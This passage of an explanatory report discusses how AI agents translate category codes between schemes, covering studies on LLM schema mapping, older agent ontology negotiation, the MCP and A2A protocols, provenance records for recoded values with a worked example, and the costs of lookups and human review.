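| LabAlignAgent | Both hospitals' test names | LOINC, and an acceptance threshold chosen on some of the pairs |
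| Business terms (Kim and colleagues) | At most the questions | A hand-written description of every database |
| OGDA | The questions, and files without a prepared ontology | Time to explore the files and any documentation |

Lee, Hong and colleagues call SICdb unseen because its September 2024 version came out after the model's training data ended. But their bibliography dates the database to 2023, so the model may have seen an earlier version.

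The hospital tests in Guangdong and Saudi Arabia are better evidence about unfamiliar source schemes, but both times the receiving scheme was LOINC, a public standard the models probably knew. None of these studies tested the harder case, where a familiar name has an unusual local definition.

### Agents that settle meanings between themselves

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) developed a standard for messages between software agents around 2000, long before today's language models. A sender could name the ontology that defined a message's terms, and a receiver that could not interpret the message could reply "not-understood". But naming an ontology was optional, and it helped only if the receiver knew that ontology or could translate it.

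Other work let agents negotiate the links. Ayad mentions a framework that Li and colleagues demonstrated on ontologies of beer, and a system by Santos and colleagues in which agents negotiated links between web directories, product schemas, course catalogues and company profiles. One agent might propose a link, and the other could accept it, reject it or ask for more information. The ministry's agent could ask whether a software company with foreign customers would have code 4. An answer of "no" would reveal a difference that isn't apparent from the two label names. The drawbacks, according to Ayad, are that the number of messages grows with the number of agents and that the agents may not settle on good links.

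Agents can also start with provisional links between categories and repair them when an exchange fails. In one common research design, two agents classify the same object, then delete or weaken the link if their answers conflict. Suppose the ministry's agent and the customs agent first treat code 4 as equivalent to the grant's "exporter". They then classify a firm that ships goods abroad but earns only 3% of its revenue there. The firm falls under code 4 but is not an "exporter" under the grant's rules, so the agents downgrade the link from "equivalent" to "overlapping".

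This only works if the agents come across a firm that meets only one of the definitions and can see that the exchange failed. If they discuss only large manufacturers that meet both, they won't discover that the link is false. They would also miss the 140 qualifying firms without code 4 if the customs agent sends only firms that have the code.

### What current protocols let a sender declare

Many agents now communicate through two open standards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to each other. Google published A2A in April 2025, and more than 150 organisations support it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation.

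An MCP tool can publish a schema for its output. According to the AI Alliance, MCP's July 2026 revision allows the full vocabulary of JSON Schema, a language for describing data formats. A sender can therefore list the values a field may contain. In an example from the Claude Code Catalog, a status can be "healthy", "degraded" or "down". A program can reject any other value, but the list does not define how many errors make a system "degraded".

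A sender could put that definition in the schema's general description field, but JSON Schema has no standard keyword for a code list's name, maintainer or edition. Under Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), every request carries the protocol's version number, but this doesn't identify the version of any codes in the data.

A2A has a similar gap. One goal of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is to let agents negotiate whether to exchange text, files or structured data. Each agent publishes a card describing its skills. In Google Cloud's documentation, each skill has an id, a name, a description, tags, examples, and input and output modes. The default modes are media types, according to a summary by the Lossless Group. A media type such as "application/json" lets the receiver parse a file, but not work out what code 4 means.

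A2A agents can also declare extensions, which Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists among an agent's capabilities. According to Aion's *what are extensions*, each extension has its own identifier and specification and can require data to follow a particular schema. A2UI, an extension for user interfaces, already uses metadata to label its data. Statistical offices could define an extension that requires every code to be sent with its classification scheme and edition, though it would help only if both agents supported it. Otherwise, a sender can describe its codes in free text or leave them unexplained.

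### A record that survives the handover

An agent can attach the necessary information to each coded value with any protocol. In this invented example, an agent recodes two firms from an old business register into a new classification. Old code 12 maps to one new code, while old code 27, "printing and design", splits into two.

| Field | First firm | Second firm |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | 12 | 27 |
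| Scheme and edition | Business register, 2019 | Business register, 2019 |
| Translated category | Bakeries | Printing, or design |
| Link type | Exact | One of the two; no other candidates |
| Conversion weights | – | 0.7 printing, 0.3 design |
| Confidence in the link | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Source of the link | Official table, version 3 | Official table, version 3 |

The confidence of 0.95 is the chance that the second firm belongs to one of the two new categories, and the conversion weight of 0.7 is the share of such firms that are printers. The chance that this firm is a printer is about 0.95 × 0.7, or 67%. If the agent passed on only "printing, confidence 0.95", the next agent would treat a fairly uncertain guess as almost certain.

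An agent also has to choose the right type of link. SKOS, a widely used vocabulary for linking categories, has link types for exact, close, broader, narrower and related matches. LabAlignAgent uses exact matches. An agent could represent the split as two narrower matches, but these would not show that the list of candidates is complete or that each firm belongs to only one of them, so the record has to state both.

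Suppose a second agent receives the two firms. It can use the bakery's new category directly. What it should do with the other firm depends on the task:

- To count printers, it adds 0.7 to printing and 0.3 to design.
- To count firms in a broader group that contains both categories, it adds 1 and does not need to choose.
- To invite printers to a training course, it looks for more evidence. If the firm's description mentions printing labels for jars, the agent can choose "printing", but it should keep the original code and note the reason.
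- If it finds no evidence, it passes on both candidates or stops and asks a person.

If the second agent needs a third classification, it should start again from code 27 rather than from "printing", because chaining translations can create false links.

### The cost of lookups and human review

An agent can reduce the computation needed for lookups by translating each category once and storing the result. The 288 test names from Beth Israel cover more than 99.9% of about 10.6 million laboratory records. With five votes per name, LabBridge would need 1,440 model choices to translate these names, assuming no retries, compared with about 53 million to translate every record separately.

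Preparing an ontology can also save money overall. With DeepSeek, OGDA cost about 2.5 cents per question, half of it for building the ontologies, while the simple coding agent cost 1.5 cents. With GPT-6-Luna, OGDA was cheaper, at 0.6 cents compared with 1.3, because it spent much less on answering each question. These are averages over 343 questions, and an agent that asked only one question of a new source would pay the whole cost of preparation.

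Human review probably costs more, since an expert spending two minutes per name would need nearly ten hours to check all 288. Reviewing only the tests that LabBridge flags would be faster, but it would miss codes that exist but are wrong for the test. Starting with the categories that affect the most records or the most serious decisions makes more sense. In Guangdong, accuracy was 85% on the most common 30% of test names and 93% on the least common 30%. Wu, Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because common tests often require fine distinctions, such as potassium in serum, plasma or whole blood. An expert who began with the common names would therefore find more errors, each affecting more records.

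### Whether better models will remove the need

A capable enough model might read both codebooks, notice how the definitions differ and convert the data without a table or a prepared layer. Some evidence supports this. Replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised EMR-AGENT's F1 on SICdb from 0.54 to 0.63, and current models are much stronger than either. Prepared layers also go out of date, so an agent that didn't need them would avoid one source of error.

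A better model cannot recover information that is missing from both the data and the codebook. Documentation helped EMR-AGENT on all three databases. OGDA's advantage was also larger with the two models that scored higher without it. However, all the models in that comparison ran with extended reasoning switched off, so the results may be weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform.

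Stored translations are also easy to check and give repeatable results, however good the model is. Better models will probably make translations easier to write and replace some of the layers people now build by hand, but an agent given only a list headed "Exporters" will still need the definition that applies to it.
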